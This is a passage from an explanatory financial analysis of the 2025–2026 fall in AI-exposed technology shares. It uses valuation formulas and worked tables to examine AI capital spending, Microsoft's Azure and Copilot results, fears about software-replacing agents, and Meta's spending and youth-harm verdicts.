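| 8% | 4.5% | 29 |
| 8.5% | 5% | 29 |
| 8.5% | 4.5% | 25 |

Lowering the growth rate by half a percentage point cuts the share's value by 14%, and so does raising the discount rate by the same amount. Together, the two changes cut it by 25%, as much as the Nasdaq 100's valuation multiple fell.

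With an 8% discount rate and 5% growth, 13% of a share's value comes from the first five years, and about three-quarters comes from cash more than ten years away. An investor could therefore accept every forecast for 2026 and 2027 and still sell because of doubts about 2036.

The formula is better for showing these effects than for pricing a real company. Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) warn in *Competitive Advantage Period*, a report from Morgan Stanley's investment arm, that growth rates well above inflation produce unrealistic values. A company growing 5% a year forever would probably outgrow the economy.

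The two middle rows of the table give the same value for different reasons, so the price alone cannot show whether investors expect less growth or require a higher return. Wang and Chen call this a joint-test problem, because anyone who judges a price too high or too low is also assuming a discount rate. The problem mattered in practice in March 2026, because the war in Iran had changed the outlook for interest rates while doubts about AI were growing.

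In early March, Amazon traded at 23 times expected earnings, half its ten-year average, while Apple traded at 29 times, well above its average of 22, according to *Big tech stocks were expensive. Then the market turned on AI* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026). Apple planned capex of only $13.4 billion in its fiscal year. Higher interest rates alone should have lowered both multiples, so investors were probably marking down the heavy spenders in particular. But Apple's revenue growth was also improving, which would have raised its multiple anyway.

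### Why heavy capital spending lowers the multiple

The constant-growth formula is based on cash, but the price-to-earnings ratio is based on profit, so a company that keeps less cash from each dollar of profit should have a lower multiple, unless the money it reinvests earns a good return. Wittenstein and Vlastelica reported that analysts expected the four hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to shrink by more than half in 2026, to $94 billion. Goldman Sachs put the big AI spenders' expected 2026 profit at $450 billion, according to Fortune (2026). If the two figures cover the same companies, those companies would have about 21 cents of free cash flow for each dollar of profit.

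Mauboussin and Callahan give a version of the formula that includes the return on reinvested money. For a company without debt, it becomes:

multiple of profit = (1 − growth rate ÷ return on new investment) ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

To grow, the company must reinvest a share of its profit equal to the growth rate divided by the return. The next table keeps the discount rate at 8% and growth at 5%.

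| Return on new investment | Share of profit reinvested | Multiple of profit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 28 |
| 20% | 25% | 25 |
| 13% | 38% | 21 |
| 10% | 50% | 17 |
| 8% | 63% | 12.5 |
| 6% | 83% | 6 |

If the expected return fell from 30% to 13%, the multiple would fall from 28 to 21, even with no change in growth or interest rates. Investors did not necessarily make this exact revision, but the example shows that they could have marked the shares down by a quarter while still expecting the data centers to be profitable.

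Data centers also raise fixed costs. *What Does Hyperscaler Capex Have to Earn?*, by Shipp and Beale (2026), analysts at the brokerage LPL, combines Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses into one average business. On consensus forecasts, that business's depreciation rises from 16.8% of revenue in 2025 to 31.6% in 2030. Depreciation does not fall when customers leave. Suppose two companies each have $100 of revenue and $30 of profit, but one has $10 of fixed costs and the other has $40. If revenue and all other costs drop 10%, profit falls 13% at the first company and 23% at the second.

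Larger swings in profit can raise the discount rate too. Shareholders can protect themselves against one company's bad luck by owning many companies, but not against a slump that hits most of them at once. Wang and Chen argue that AI profits may carry the risk of such a slump because they depend on the investment cycle, energy prices and a few very large companies. Brett Ewing, a strategist at First Franklin Financial Services, told Bloomberg that companies with so many physical assets "deserve different multiples and different expectations."

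### When spending adds value

An investment adds value for shareholders only if its return exceeds the cost of capital. In the table above, a company whose new investments earn exactly 8% has a multiple of 12.5, the same as if it paid out all its profit and never grew. If they earn less, each new data center reduces the company's value.

This gives a rough way to divide the Nasdaq 100's multiple. If the discount rate stayed at 8%, investors were paying 12.5 times earnings for existing profits and the rest for future investments that would beat the cost of capital. The part for future investments fell from 15.5 to 8.5 times earnings, or by about 45%. Most of the hyperscalers' investments were still to come. S&P Global (2026) calculated that they had spent $1.1 trillion in five years and that analysts expected them to spend another $5.3 trillion by 2030.

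Shipp and Beale modeled four outcomes for their average cloud business, which earned a 16.7% return on its capital in 2025.

| Scenario | Yearly revenue growth, 2025–2030 | Operating margin in 2030 | Return on capital in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus demand, greater efficiency | 34% | 41% | 22.9% |
| Consensus forecasts | 34% | about 36% | 17.1% |
| Weaker demand, spending cut back | 22% | 24% | 8.7% |
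| Weak demand, spending stays high | 18% | 18% | 4.7% |

In the third scenario, revenue still grows 22% a year, but the return barely exceeds an 8% cost of capital and would fall short of the 9.1% cost of capital that Mauboussin and Callahan estimate for Microsoft. Demand for AI can therefore grow quickly while the investment disappoints shareholders.

Even in the consensus forecasts, the return dips to 13.9% in 2027. That is an average across old and new data centers, so if the old ones keep earning what they did in 2025, the new ones must earn less than 13.9%.

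In January, Goldman Sachs calculated that if capex averaged $500 billion a year, the companies would need over $1 trillion of annual profit, more than double the 2026 forecast, to keep returns at the level investors were used to. Spending that missed this target could still be worthwhile, since a 13% return exceeds an 8% cost of capital. But investors who had paid for a 30% return would pay less for the shares.

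Defensive spending is harder to judge. Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year with no growth, making it worth $250 billion at a discount rate of 8%. AI rivals then threaten to take $8 billion of that annual profit.

| | Value of future profit | Cost of defense | What shareholders have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the threat | $250 billion | none | $250 billion |
| The company does nothing | $150 billion | none | $150 billion |
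| It defends itself cheaply | $250 billion | $60 billion | $190 billion |
| It defends itself at great expense | $250 billion | $120 billion | $130 billion |

Spending $60 billion to save $8 billion a year of profit returns 13%, which passes the test. Shareholders are still $60 billion poorer than before the threat, so an investor can agree with the decision to spend and sell the shares anyway. Spending $120 billion to save the same profit returns 6.7%, which fails the test, so the company would do better to give up the profit.

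When every company spends on AI to defend itself against the others, customers may get most of the benefit. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran, quoted by the research firm New Constructs, expects AI to "lower profitability in the aggregate" even if it delivers the promised gains in productivity. LPL's analysts accept that a company may have a strategic reason to make investments that return less than the cost of capital, but shareholders can hardly verify such a reason.

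### Did low multiples make the shares cheap?

Many Wall Street strategists thought so. On 30 March the Nasdaq 100's multiple was 1.7 points above that of the S&P 500, the broader index of large American companies. The gap had been that narrow only a quarter of the time since the aftermath of the dot-com bust, according to Bloomberg data published by Advisor Perspectives (2026). After the gap narrowed similarly in September 2013, the Nasdaq 100 had its best quarterly performance relative to the S&P 500 in six quarters.

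Michael Wilson of Morgan Stanley thought investors in the Magnificent Seven had already allowed for falling free cash flow and doubtful returns. He noted that the group traded at about 24 times expected earnings and makers of consumer staples at 22 times, even though the technology companies' earnings were expected to grow more than three times as fast (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI trade is over*).

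These arguments depend on the earnings forecasts. Kevin Gordon of the brokerage Charles Schwab warned that the forecasts did not yet reflect a long war. Mauboussin and Callahan note that analysts' forecasts tend to be too optimistic and are especially unreliable for companies with high fixed costs, which the hyperscalers were becoming.

A 12-month earnings forecast includes little of the depreciation on equipment that companies are still installing, so a price-to-earnings multiple based on it can be too low. A share that costs $210, with expected earnings of $10, has a multiple of 21. If $2 of extra depreciation arrives after the forecast period and revenue does not grow to cover it, lasting earnings are $8 and the real multiple is about 26. Earnings would have to be a quarter below the forecast to bring the multiple back to 28.

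The consensus forecasts that Shipp and Beale used already assumed that depreciation would nearly double as a share of revenue. Margins still widened in those forecasts because analysts expected revenue to grow by about a third every year. The risk was that revenue would grow more slowly while depreciation rose as forecast.

AI chip purchases can also temporarily inflate the combined profit of an index that contains both the buyers and the sellers. Suppose a hyperscaler pays $60 billion for chips, and the chip designer keeps $36 billion of that as profit. The hyperscaler deducts only $10 billion a year for six years, so the purchase raises the two companies' combined profit by $26 billion in the first year, before the chips have earned anything. If the chips never earn anything, the purchase lowers combined profit by $10 billion in each of the next five years. Goldman Sachs estimated that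 AI infrastructure investment would produce about 40% of the S&P 500's earnings growth in 2026, so some of the profit that made shares look cheap depended on the spending that investors doubted.

A share can trade at a low multiple even when its price depends on demanding expectations. Mauboussin and Callahan calculated that to justify its share price of around $370 on 31 March, Microsoft would have to keep finding investments that return more than its cost of capital for 17 to 18 years. This assumes that its operating profit after tax grows 11% a year beyond the next few years. For most growing or mature companies, the equivalent period is between 5 and 20 years.

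Investors who bought in March still did well. MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq 100 closed at a record 31,224.47 on 6 October, 35% above its close on 27 March. The index then fell steeply and ended November at 27,065.43, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026). That was 17% above the March close.

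Rising profit forecasts produced that gain. Capital Economics, a research firm, had predicted in March that valuations would recover, but *QQQ (NASDAQ: QQQ) Hits Lowest Forward Valuation Since 2016* (Prior, 2026) reports that a fund tracking the index was trading at only 17.5 times expected earnings by early December. Because the multiple fell by a sixth while the index rose, expected earnings must have grown by roughly 30–40% since March, depending on which day's price Prior used. Part of that growth again came from the forecast window moving forward, this time by eight months.

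The argument that the shares were cheap was therefore right about profits in 2026 but has so far been wrong about the multiple. The multiple also fell for reasons other than AI spending. *芯片股五周跌30%，科技板块估值腰斩，华尔街怎么看？* (樊, 2026) links November's selling to fears of tighter AI regulation after the American midterm elections.

The objection about depreciation remains untested, because most of the cost of the equipment bought in 2026 will reduce profits in later years. Analysts also raised their profit forecasts for technology companies by about 17% in the three months to late October, according to a note by Keith Lerner and Jake Reid of Truist Wealth, quoted in EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Information Technology Sector Trades at Valuation Discount* (2026). Lerner and Reid called earnings estimates "the key risk".

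## Why Microsoft fell about 34%

Microsoft's shares fell from about $541 in late October 2025 to $356.77 on 27 March 2026, while its revenue and profit kept growing at double-digit rates. Investors worried that the company was spending too much on AI data centers, and that other companies' AI products would replace its software or force it to charge less. Microsoft's results gave some support to the worry about spending but very little to the worry about competition. The shares recovered to a record in October 2026, then fell again.

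### Three stretches of the fall

The January and March prices below are closing prices from Stock Alarm, a market-data site. The October price is estimated from the reported 34% fall, so it could be wrong by several dollars.

| Stretch | Price at start | Price at end | Change | Part of the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October to 28 January | about $541 | $481.63 | −11% | 32% |
| 28 to 29 January | $481.63 | $433.50 | −10% | 26% |
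| 29 January to 27 March | $433.50 | $356.77 | −18% | 42% |

The drop on 29 January drew most of the attention, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the loss.

The first stretch of the fall began with Microsoft's results for the quarter to September 2025. Azure's revenue grew 40%, CIO Dive reported. Microsoft's capex was $34.9 billion, more than the $30 billion its officials had predicted, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), a research firm that follows the company. Amy Hood explained the increase: "We know we're behind. We do need to spend." Satya Nadella, the chief executive, planned to increase AI capacity by 80% that fiscal year and nearly double the company's data center footprint within two years.

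By 21 January the shares had dropped to $444.11, about 18% below their October price. They then gained 8% in the five trading days before the next results. The fall on 29 January left the price only 2% below its 21 January level. The price therefore already reflected much of the doubt before Microsoft reported, and investors who bought in the week before the results were hoping for very good news.

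### The results of 28 January

The results were good by most measures. Revenue rose 17%, operating income rose 21%, and both revenue and earnings beat the forecasts listed in investingLive's *Microsoft Q2 FY2026 beats estimates* (2026). Azure's growth here is in constant currency, which removes the effect of exchange rates.

| Quarter to December 2025 | Result | Analysts' forecast |
|---|---|---|
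| Revenue | $81.3 billion | $80.3 billion |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $4.14 | $3.92 |
| Azure growth | 38% | 38% |

Many investors were hoping for more than the official forecast. GeekWire (2026), a Seattle technology news site, put the "whisper number", or investors' unofficial expectation, for Azure's growth at 39.4%. Capital spending was $37.5 billion, up 66% from a year earlier. The next day the shares closed down 10%, erasing $357 billion of market value. It was Microsoft's largest one-day dollar loss and its seventh-largest percentage fall since it went public in 1986.

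That disappointment was over a small amount of revenue. Azure brought in just over $100 billion in the fiscal year to June 2026, up 41%, so it had averaged roughly $18 billion a quarter the year before. Missing the whisper number by 1.4 percentage points therefore meant about $250 million less revenue, and Microsoft lost about 1,400 times that in market value. Investors can only have reacted so strongly because they took the miss as a sign of results in later years.

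Keith Weiss, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, told Hood on the earnings call that investors doubted the return on the spending because capex was growing faster than they had expected and Azure perhaps a little slower. Hood replied that Azure's growth depended on how many chips Microsoft chose to give it. The company first supplied its own AI products, such as Copilot, and then its researchers, and Azure's customers got what remained. Microsoft calculated that Azure's growth would have been above 40% if it had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters.

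This answer is plausible, since customers wanted more capacity than Microsoft had. It also means Azure's growth rate understated what the new chips could earn. But Copilot's revenue has to cover the cost of the chips it uses, and investors had less evidence that it would.

The one-day fall can't be attributed to capex alone, because the results contained other bad news. Microsoft's forecast for its Windows and devices business was more than $1 billion below what analysts expected. The company expected its cloud gross margin to slip from 67% to 65%. It also disclosed that OpenAI accounted for 45% of its backlog, which GeekWire thought concerned investors most.

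*Microsoft sued by shareholders over Azure slowdown and AI spending* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Michigan pension fund sued Microsoft in June, accusing it of concealing an Azure slowdown and surging AI costs before the January fall. Azure's published growth slowed only slightly, from 40% in October to 39% in January before adjusting for currency. The accusation depends on what managers knew and did not disclose.

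### Copilot's 15 million users

Microsoft 365 is the subscription that includes Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. Companies pay a monthly fee for each employee's subscription, or "seat", and can add the AI assistant Copilot for a list price of $30 per seat a month. In January, companies were paying for Copilot on 15 million of their more than 450 million seats, or about 3%.

Discounts of 20–40% off Copilot's list price were the norm by April, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). The table shows Copilot's estimated yearly revenue at full price and at a 30% discount, with its share of seats always based on a total of 450 million.

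| Results published | Paid Copilot seats | Share of business seats | Revenue at list price | Revenue at 30% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million | 3.3% | $5.4 billion | $3.8 billion |
| April 2026 | 20 million | 4.4% | $7.2 billion | $5.0 billion |
| July 2026 | over 30 million | 6.7% | $10.8 billion | $7.6 billion |

After the January results, analysts at UBS wrote that Microsoft needed to "prove" its investments were good. They concluded from conversations with customers that Copilot was not the reason Microsoft 365's business revenue had grown 16%. A rough calculation supports this. Paid Copilot seats rose by about 14 million in the year to April, which at a 30% discount adds $3.6 billion a year. Microsoft 365's business revenue was running at about $98 billion a year, so Copilot explains roughly a quarter of its growth. The rest came from additional seats, more expensive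 subscriptions and exchange rates.

Adoption then accelerated. Microsoft added about 5 million seats in the quarter it reported in April and about 10 million in the next. Microsoft (2026) listed several large orders on its July call, including 505,000 seats for England's National Health Service and 200,000 for the bank HSBC. Orders of that size suggest some customers had moved beyond trials.

Even so, $7.6 billion a year was less than a fifth of the $41 billion Microsoft spent on capex in a single quarter. Copilot uses only part of that equipment, so its revenue doesn't have to cover the full cost, but most of the return still has to come from Azure.

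In October, Nadella told analysts that the number of people using Copilot had grown 50% in one quarter, but he declined to give the number of paid seats (Wheatley, 2026, *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*). Hood added that a new, more expensive bundle that includes Copilot had reached millions of seats. Usage figures are weaker evidence than seat counts because they don't show what customers pay.

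### The fear that AI agents would replace software

An AI agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task with little supervision. In early February, Anthropic released tools for lawyers and financial researchers, and investors sold shares in companies that serve those professions. Some of the selling that month was indiscriminate. For example, logistics shares tumbled after an announcement by a tiny firm that had once been in the karaoke business, according to Wittenstein and Vlastelica.

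Agents could hurt Microsoft even if companies kept using Excel. An employer that needs fewer office workers buys fewer software licenses. If the remaining employees ask an agent from OpenAI or Anthropic to prepare their spreadsheets, the employer has little reason to pay extra for Copilot. And once employees rarely open Excel themselves, the employer can more credibly threaten to switch to cheaper software when its contract is up for renewal.

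The profit at stake is large. The division that contains Office earned $20.6 billion of Microsoft's $38.3 billion operating profit in the last quarter of 2025, according to Microsoft (2026). That division kept 60 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit, while the division that contains Azure kept 42 cents. Office profits also help pay for the data centers.

If AI agents cut Microsoft 365's business revenue by 10%, Microsoft would lose about $10 billion a year, nearly all of it profit, because its costs would hardly change. That is about 6% of its yearly operating income. For this fear alone to explain the 18% fall between 29 January and 27 March, with no change in the price-to-earnings ratio, investors would have to expect agents to cut that revenue by about $27 billion a year, or more than a quarter. Investors could reach a similar price by expecting a smaller loss and slower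 growth afterwards.

Microsoft's results show no such loss so far. Paid business seats grew 6% in both the year to December 2025 and the year to June 2026. In July the company expected revenue from its business subscriptions to grow about 15% in the following quarter. It also began charging for some AI services by usage, which would let it earn money from work that agents do without an employee.

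This evidence is reassuring about 2026 but is a weak guide to 2029. Many Microsoft 365 contracts run for three years, so a customer that wanted fewer seats in February may have to wait to reduce them. The growth also came mainly from small businesses and frontline workers, such as shop staff, whose subscriptions cost less than those of the office workers most exposed to AI agents.

### Can AI be too weak and too strong at once?

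Microsoft could lose from AI that works very well, because the companies that pay for AI do not collect all its benefits. The two fears are therefore compatible, contrary to Julia Wang's objection.

A business pays Microsoft $100 a year for software. It then moves half the work to another company's agent, so it pays Microsoft $50 for software and the other company $30 for the agent. The agent's developer spends $20 of that $30 on cloud computing. In the table, the profit margins of Microsoft's two divisions stay at 60% for software and 42% for cloud computing.

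| | Before | Agent runs on Azure | Agent runs on a rival's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's total cost | $100 | $80 | $80 |
| Microsoft's software profit | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| Microsoft's cloud profit | $0 | $8 | $0 |
| Microsoft's total profit | $60 | $38 | $30 |

The customer saves $20, and the developer has $10 left for its other costs. Microsoft loses more than a third of its profit even when the agent runs in Microsoft's data centers. Azure's revenue would still be growing quickly, so fast growth at Azure does not refute the fear about software. To judge that fear, investors need to look at seats and prices in Microsoft 365.

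Wang's objection does rule out the most extreme combination, in which agents replace office software on a large scale while the world's data centers stand empty, because those agents would need enormous amounts of computing. Microsoft could still suffer both losses if its rivals supplied most of that computing or if computing prices fell sharply. For shareholders in all four hyperscalers, though, the two risks partly offset each other.

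### February and March

Microsoft published no quarterly results between 29 January and 27 March, so the largest of the decline's three stretches came from changes in investors' expectations and in the return they required. The share price fell in two steps with a long pause between them.

- 29 January to 5 February: down 9%, to $393.67. More than half of this came on 5 February, the day after Alphabet announced its capex plan.
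- 5 February to 18 March: almost unchanged, at $391.79.
- 18 to 27 March: down 9%, to $356.77, as the Nasdaq 100 slid into its correction.

The fear about software and the doubts about spending both peaked during the first step, so their effects cannot be separated using daily prices. During the pause, investors had plenty to worry about, but the shares recovered from each setback and even rose about 4% in the first week of the war in Iran.

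During that pause, in late February, the research firm Citrini Research published the best-known statement of the fear about software. It described a scenario in which rapid progress in AI leads to a crisis by 2028. Highly paid office workers lose their jobs in large numbers and default on their mortgages, and share prices collapse. The scenario soon became known as the Citrini report, and millions of people saw it online. It was especially bad for Microsoft, because the company's most valuable per-user licenses are for office workers.

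On 23 February, as the Citrini report spread and tariffs were also in the news, Microsoft's shares fell 3.2%, to $384.47. IBM and the software company Datadog fell too, while investors bought shares in safer businesses such as the grocery chain Kroger. Other investors criticized the report's scenario, and two days later Microsoft closed at $400.60, above its price before the report. The report had no visible lasting effect on Microsoft's share price, though it probably made more people aware of the risk.

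### The optimists' case

In March, 63 of the 67 analysts who covered Microsoft rated its shares a buy. They argued mainly that customers wanted more computing than Microsoft could supply, so new data centers would fill as soon as they opened.

Several analysts had made this case right after the January results. Dan Romanoff of the research firm Morningstar still valued the shares at $600 each, when the price was $430. Jason Ader of the investment bank William Blair noted that the number of customers with more than 35,000 Copilot seats had tripled in a year. Rick Sherlund, who has followed Microsoft since it went public, expected agents to use huge amounts of computing power as they worked with company systems and with each other. That would make agents a source of revenue for Azure as well as a threat to Office.

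Dan Ives of the brokerage Wedbush cut his price target to $575 but called the selloff a buying opportunity. He thought investors had wanted "less cap-ex spending and faster cloud/AI monetization" but got the opposite.

The number of buy ratings is poor evidence by itself, because analysts rate most large companies a buy and these ratings gave no warning of the fall. The shortage of capacity was better evidence because it was visible in sales, but it did not show whether the prices customers paid would cover the cost of the equipment.

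### A deeper low, then a record

The shares rebounded 21% from their March low to $432.92 in April, according to Convex Trade's *Microsoft (MSFT) in 2026*. BitcoinMiningStock's *Microsoft Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call* reports that Azure's revenue grew 40% in the quarter to March, more than expected, and Microsoft still could not meet demand.

Microsoft also told investors to expect $190 billion of capex in calendar 2026, compared with the roughly $145 billion assumed in the February totals. About $25 billion of the new figure was due to higher component prices and would not buy any more computing. In June the shares fell to $355.07, slightly below the March low, according to Trading Economics' *Microsoft Stock Price Hits 47-week Low* (2026). Azure's growth had not slowed in the meantime.

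The July results were a better test, because Azure accelerated again. Its revenue grew 43% from a year earlier, and Microsoft forecast about 45% for the next quarter. Hood attributed part of the improvement to getting more work out of existing chips and installing new ones faster, and customers bought the extra capacity at once. This fits her January argument that a shortage of equipment was holding back Azure's growth. The shares reached $437.04 on 30 July.

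Microsoft also lowered its capex forecast by $15 billion in July, to about $175 billion, because of an accounting change rather than a plan to build less. It had extended the assumed life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years, which under accounting rules turns some future finance leases into operating leases. Microsoft counts finance leases as capex but not operating leases. An investor who compared the forecasts without reading the explanation would have mistaken the change for a spending cut.

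On the same call, Mark Moerdler of Bernstein asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry built too much. Hood replied that chips were the largest part of the cost and took relatively little time to order, so the company could slow its purchases if demand weakened. It could also delay construction. Those steps would limit future losses but would not help with chips Microsoft already owned. Nadella mentioned that everyone was reading about 1873, the year an American railroad boom ended in a financial panic.

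By mid-October the shares had hit a record, and Microsoft was worth just over $4 trillion, about $1.4 trillion more than in late June (Bishop, *Microsoft’s wild ride*, 2026). That is roughly $540 a share, still well short of Morningstar's $600. An investor who followed Ives's advice on 30 January would have been down 17% by late March but up about 25% at the October record.

Microsoft's results on 28 October strengthened the optimists' case. Azure's revenue, which the company disclosed exactly for the first time, grew 48% to $33.2 billion. Capital spending was $45.2 billion, although Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion in July. Wheatley mentions delays at some outside providers, which may explain part of the difference.

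These figures allow a rough check of whether the spending was paying off. Microsoft's capex in 2025 was about $115 billion. If two-thirds of that is depreciated over six years and one-third over 15, yearly running costs are 10% of the purchase price, and the required return is 10%, the equipment has to bring in about $38 billion a year. Azure was bringing in about $43 billion a year more than it had 12 months earlier, which was enough to cover that. Some of this revenue came from equipment bought in 2026, so the comparison overstates the return on the 2025 spending. Counting all of the 2025 equipment has the opposite effect, because part of it served Copilot or Microsoft's researchers instead of Azure's customers.

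### Renewed doubts in November and December

The shares then fell again, even though Microsoft had beaten earnings forecasts for seven quarters in a row. By 24 November they had lost 7% in a month. Investors were worried about the company's spending plan, now $170 billion, according to *Microsoft Is Down 7% in a Month* (Jadeja, 2026). No analyst rated the shares a sell, and Wall Street's price target was above $630. The shares dropped more than 3% the next day. *Microsoft Stock Slides Over 3% As AI Rout* (International Business Times, 2026) linked the drop to tariffs, inflation and interest rates as well as a selloff in AI shares.

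By 2 December Microsoft's shares were 15% below their record. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Microsoft Sells Off Before AI CapEx Actually Peaks* (2026) summarizes a television discussion of the reasons. The panelists feared a glut of chips at Azure, but the summary offers no evidence of one, and Azure's latest results pointed to a shortage. They also thought that if investors came to expect AI spending to peak in late 2027, those investors would sell long before the peak. Meanwhile, yields on ten-year government bonds had risen above 5%, which lowers the present value of distant profits.

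Two days later The Wall Street Journal gave investors a more specific reason to worry, reporting that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI had expected more than $60 billion in the fourth quarter. Microsoft's shares fell 3.1% to $452.54 by midday on 4 December, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets* (2026). That price was 27% above their March low but at least 16% below their record.

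A stall at OpenAI threatens Microsoft's future growth more than its current revenue. Nearly 90% of the $214 billion that Microsoft's cloud business earned in its last fiscal year came from customers other than the leading AI labs. But OpenAI's contracts make up a much larger share of the revenue Microsoft expects in later years, and the share price depends most on those years.

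## Why Meta fell about 29%

Meta had no large cloud business in March 2026, so its AI spending had to pay off mainly through advertising and its own products. Microsoft, by contrast, could answer doubts about its data centers by pointing to customers waiting for Azure. Meta's shares fell 30%, from $751.67 at the close on 29 October 2025 to $525.72 at the close on 27 March 2026. The better-known figure of 29% uses a price from earlier on 27 March. Nearly a third of the fall came in the last two days, after juries in two states had found against Meta in cases about harm to young users.

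### How advertising can pay for a data center

Meta's advertising revenue is the number of ads it shows multiplied by the average price of an ad, and AI can raise both. Better recommendations keep people in the apps for longer, so Meta can show them more ads. Better targeting makes each ad more likely to produce a sale, so advertisers will pay more for it. In the third quarter of 2025, the number of ads rose 14% and the average price rose 10%, according to Meta (2025). Together, these increases account for nearly all of the 26% growth in advertising revenue.

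AI's contribution to that growth is hard to isolate because daily users also rose 8%, and Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* mentioned new advertising space in Threads and WhatsApp.

Under the payback condition, the $125 billion Meta planned to spend in 2026 would have to bring in roughly $43 billion a year that the company would not otherwise earn, equal to 21% of its 2025 revenue. This estimate assumes that two-thirds of the money goes on servers that last 5.5 years and one-third on assets that last 15, and that running costs and the required return are each 10% of the purchase price a year.

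### From the October warning to the January jump

Meta's results on 29 October 2025 were strong apart from a one-time, non-cash tax charge of $15.9 billion. But the company warned that capex would grow by notably more dollars in 2026 than in 2025, and that total expenses would grow at a significantly faster rate. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told analysts, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting," as quoted in Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025).

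Meta's shares fell 11.3% the next day. Alphabet had also raised its spending forecasts, but its shares rose 2.5%. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2025) attributed the calmer reaction to Google Cloud, whose revenue had grown 34% and whose backlog had reached $155 billion. The comparison is good evidence that investors minded Meta's lack of cloud customers, although Alphabet had also beaten earnings forecasts by a wide margin.

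The table splits the fall into stretches, using closing prices from Briefing.com for October and from Stock Alarm for 2026.

| Stretch | Price at end | Change | Change in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 to 30 October | $666.47 | −11.3% | −85 |
| 30 October to 28 January | $668.73 | +0.3% | +2 |
| 28 to 29 January | $738.31 | +10.4% | +70 |
| 29 January to 25 March | $594.89 | −19.4% | −143 |
| 25 to 27 March | $525.72 | −11.6% | −69 |

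After Meta's strong sales forecast in January, its shares rose to within 2% of their price before the October warning. They then lost all of that gain in four trading days, before Alphabet and Amazon announced their own spending plans.

The slide from 29 January to 25 March was the largest part of the fall and the hardest to explain. Meta published no quarterly results during that period, which overlapped with the February doubts about AI spending, the war in Iran and a change in the outlook for interest rates. Roytburg noted that large investors were also moving money out of big technology companies and into energy and industrial shares.

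### What a different starting date does to the 29%

The size of Meta's fall depends more on the starting date than it does for most large shares. The next table shows the fall from four dates to the closing price on 27 March. Dow Jones Newswires' *Meta Platforms Down Over 12%* (2025) gives the August record.

| Starting from | Price at start | Fall to 27 March |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2025, record close | $790.00 | 33% |
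| 29 October 2025, before the results | $751.67 | 30% |
| 30 October 2025, after the results | $666.47 | 21% |
| 29 January 2026, after the next results | $738.31 | 29% |

Measuring Meta's fall from 30 October instead of 29 October makes it nine percentage points smaller. The earlier date is defensible because the Nasdaq 100 peaked that day and the October fall was a reaction to AI spending. But the 29% then includes a loss that Meta's shares had almost completely recovered by January.

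### The cash-flow forecast in March

In March, analysts expected Meta's revenue to grow about 25% in 2026 and its capex to grow 77%, to $123.5 billion. They expected free cash flow to fall 83%, from $46 billion to under $8 billion. The $46 billion is slightly higher than Meta's own figure for 2025 because it doesn't subtract repayments on finance leases.

These forecasts imply operating cash flow of about $131 billion, before any spending on data centers. That is only 13% more than in 2025, about half the growth analysts expected in sales. Meta had warned in October that it would pay more to outside cloud providers and for AI specialists. Both costs reduce operating cash flow, whereas depreciation uses no cash and so can't explain the slower growth.

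Free cash flow of $8 billion would leave little for shareholders. Meta was paying about $5.3 billion a year in dividends and had spent $26 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025.

### Investors had seen something similar in 2022

On 27 October 2022, Meta's shares fell 24.6%. Zuckerberg was spending heavily on the metaverse, a network of virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets, and investors saw few signs of customers. Meta's revenue had also just shrunk by 4%. The shares' worst day since then was 30 October 2025.

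Meta never earned back what it spent on the metaverse. In the third quarter of 2025 Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets and smart glasses, had revenue of $470 million and an operating loss of $4.4 billion. Meta's planned capex for 2026 was about seven times what Reality Labs would lose in a year at that rate. Reality Labs' losses reduced profit immediately, whereas Meta spreads the cost of AI servers over 5.5 years. A mistake with AI would therefore be more expensive and take longer to show up in profit.

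The AI spending was much easier to justify than the 2022 spending in one respect, because AI could improve a business that already earned $20 billion a quarter. That probably explains why investors reacted less strongly in 2025. But as in 2022, shareholders who opposed the spending could only sell their shares, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes.

The huge rise in Meta's shares after 2022 followed deep cuts to jobs and other costs, not a success in virtual reality, so it is a weaker reason to trust Zuckerberg's judgment than it may seem. Meta was still cutting back in March 2026, when about 700 people at Reality Labs lost their jobs (Oreskovic, 2026, *Meta’s back-to-back courtroom losses*).

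### The verdicts in New Mexico and Los Angeles

In the last week of March, Meta lost the first two American trials from a wave of lawsuits accusing social media companies of harming children. A New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million for misleading users about children's safety on its platforms and enabling the exploitation of children. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design or operation of Instagram and YouTube. The jury awarded a 20-year-old woman $3 million for harm to her mental health and recommended another $3 million as punishment.

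The Los Angeles verdict came on 25 March. Meta's shares fell 8.0% on the 26th and 4.0% on the 27th. The falls cost shareholders about $175 billion, compared with a total of $381 million for the two awards.

Investors were thinking about the cases still to come. More than 2,400 similar lawsuits were before one federal judge, and thousands more were in California's courts, according to Varghese (2026), in *Meta shares slip after US jury verdicts raise concerns*. A federal law has long protected platforms from liability for what their users post, but these cases challenged the design of the apps. Varghese and Rooprai (2026), in *Meta shares drop on fears US verdicts open door to deluge*, reported fears that Meta might have to change the features that support its advertising sales.

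The two days account for $69, or 31%, of the $226 that each share lost after 29 October. On 25 March the shares were already 21% below their October price, so Meta would have been in a bear market without the verdicts.

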